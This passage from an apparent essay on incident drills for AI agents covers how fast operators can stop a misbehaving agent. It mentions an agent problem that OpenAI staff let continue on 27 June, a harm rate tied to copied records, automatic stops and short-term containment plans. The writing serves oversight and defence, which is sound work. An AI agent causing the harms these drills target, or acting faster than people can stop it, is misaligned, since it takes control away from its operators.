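Another objection is that drills are easier than real events. The signals are usually clearer, only one thing goes wrong at a time, and nobody fears for their job. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a team is ready, but a bad one is strong evidence of a problem, because a team that needs three hours to stop an agent in a drill is unlikely to be faster in a crisis. Organisers can make the signals less clear, for example by planting a message board in the middle of a hacking test. This would show whether responders could recognise the problem that OpenAI's staff let continue on 27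 June.

A process that works for today's agents may also be too slow for the next ones. Operators can reduce this risk by repeating the tests whenever they change models and recalculating the time limits from the new rate of harm. If that rate doubled every 122 days, the 30-minute limit for copied records would fall below four minutes within about a year. A person could hardly investigate and decide in that time, so the operator should start building an automatic stop well before then.

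New tests still won't cover a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, so it helps to have a response that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Brennen says that understanding a failure can take weeks, and recommends that before deployment, every AI system have a short-term containment plan for what to do with it in the meantime. Staff can rehearse that plan by stopping the agent and keeping essential work going without it for a day.
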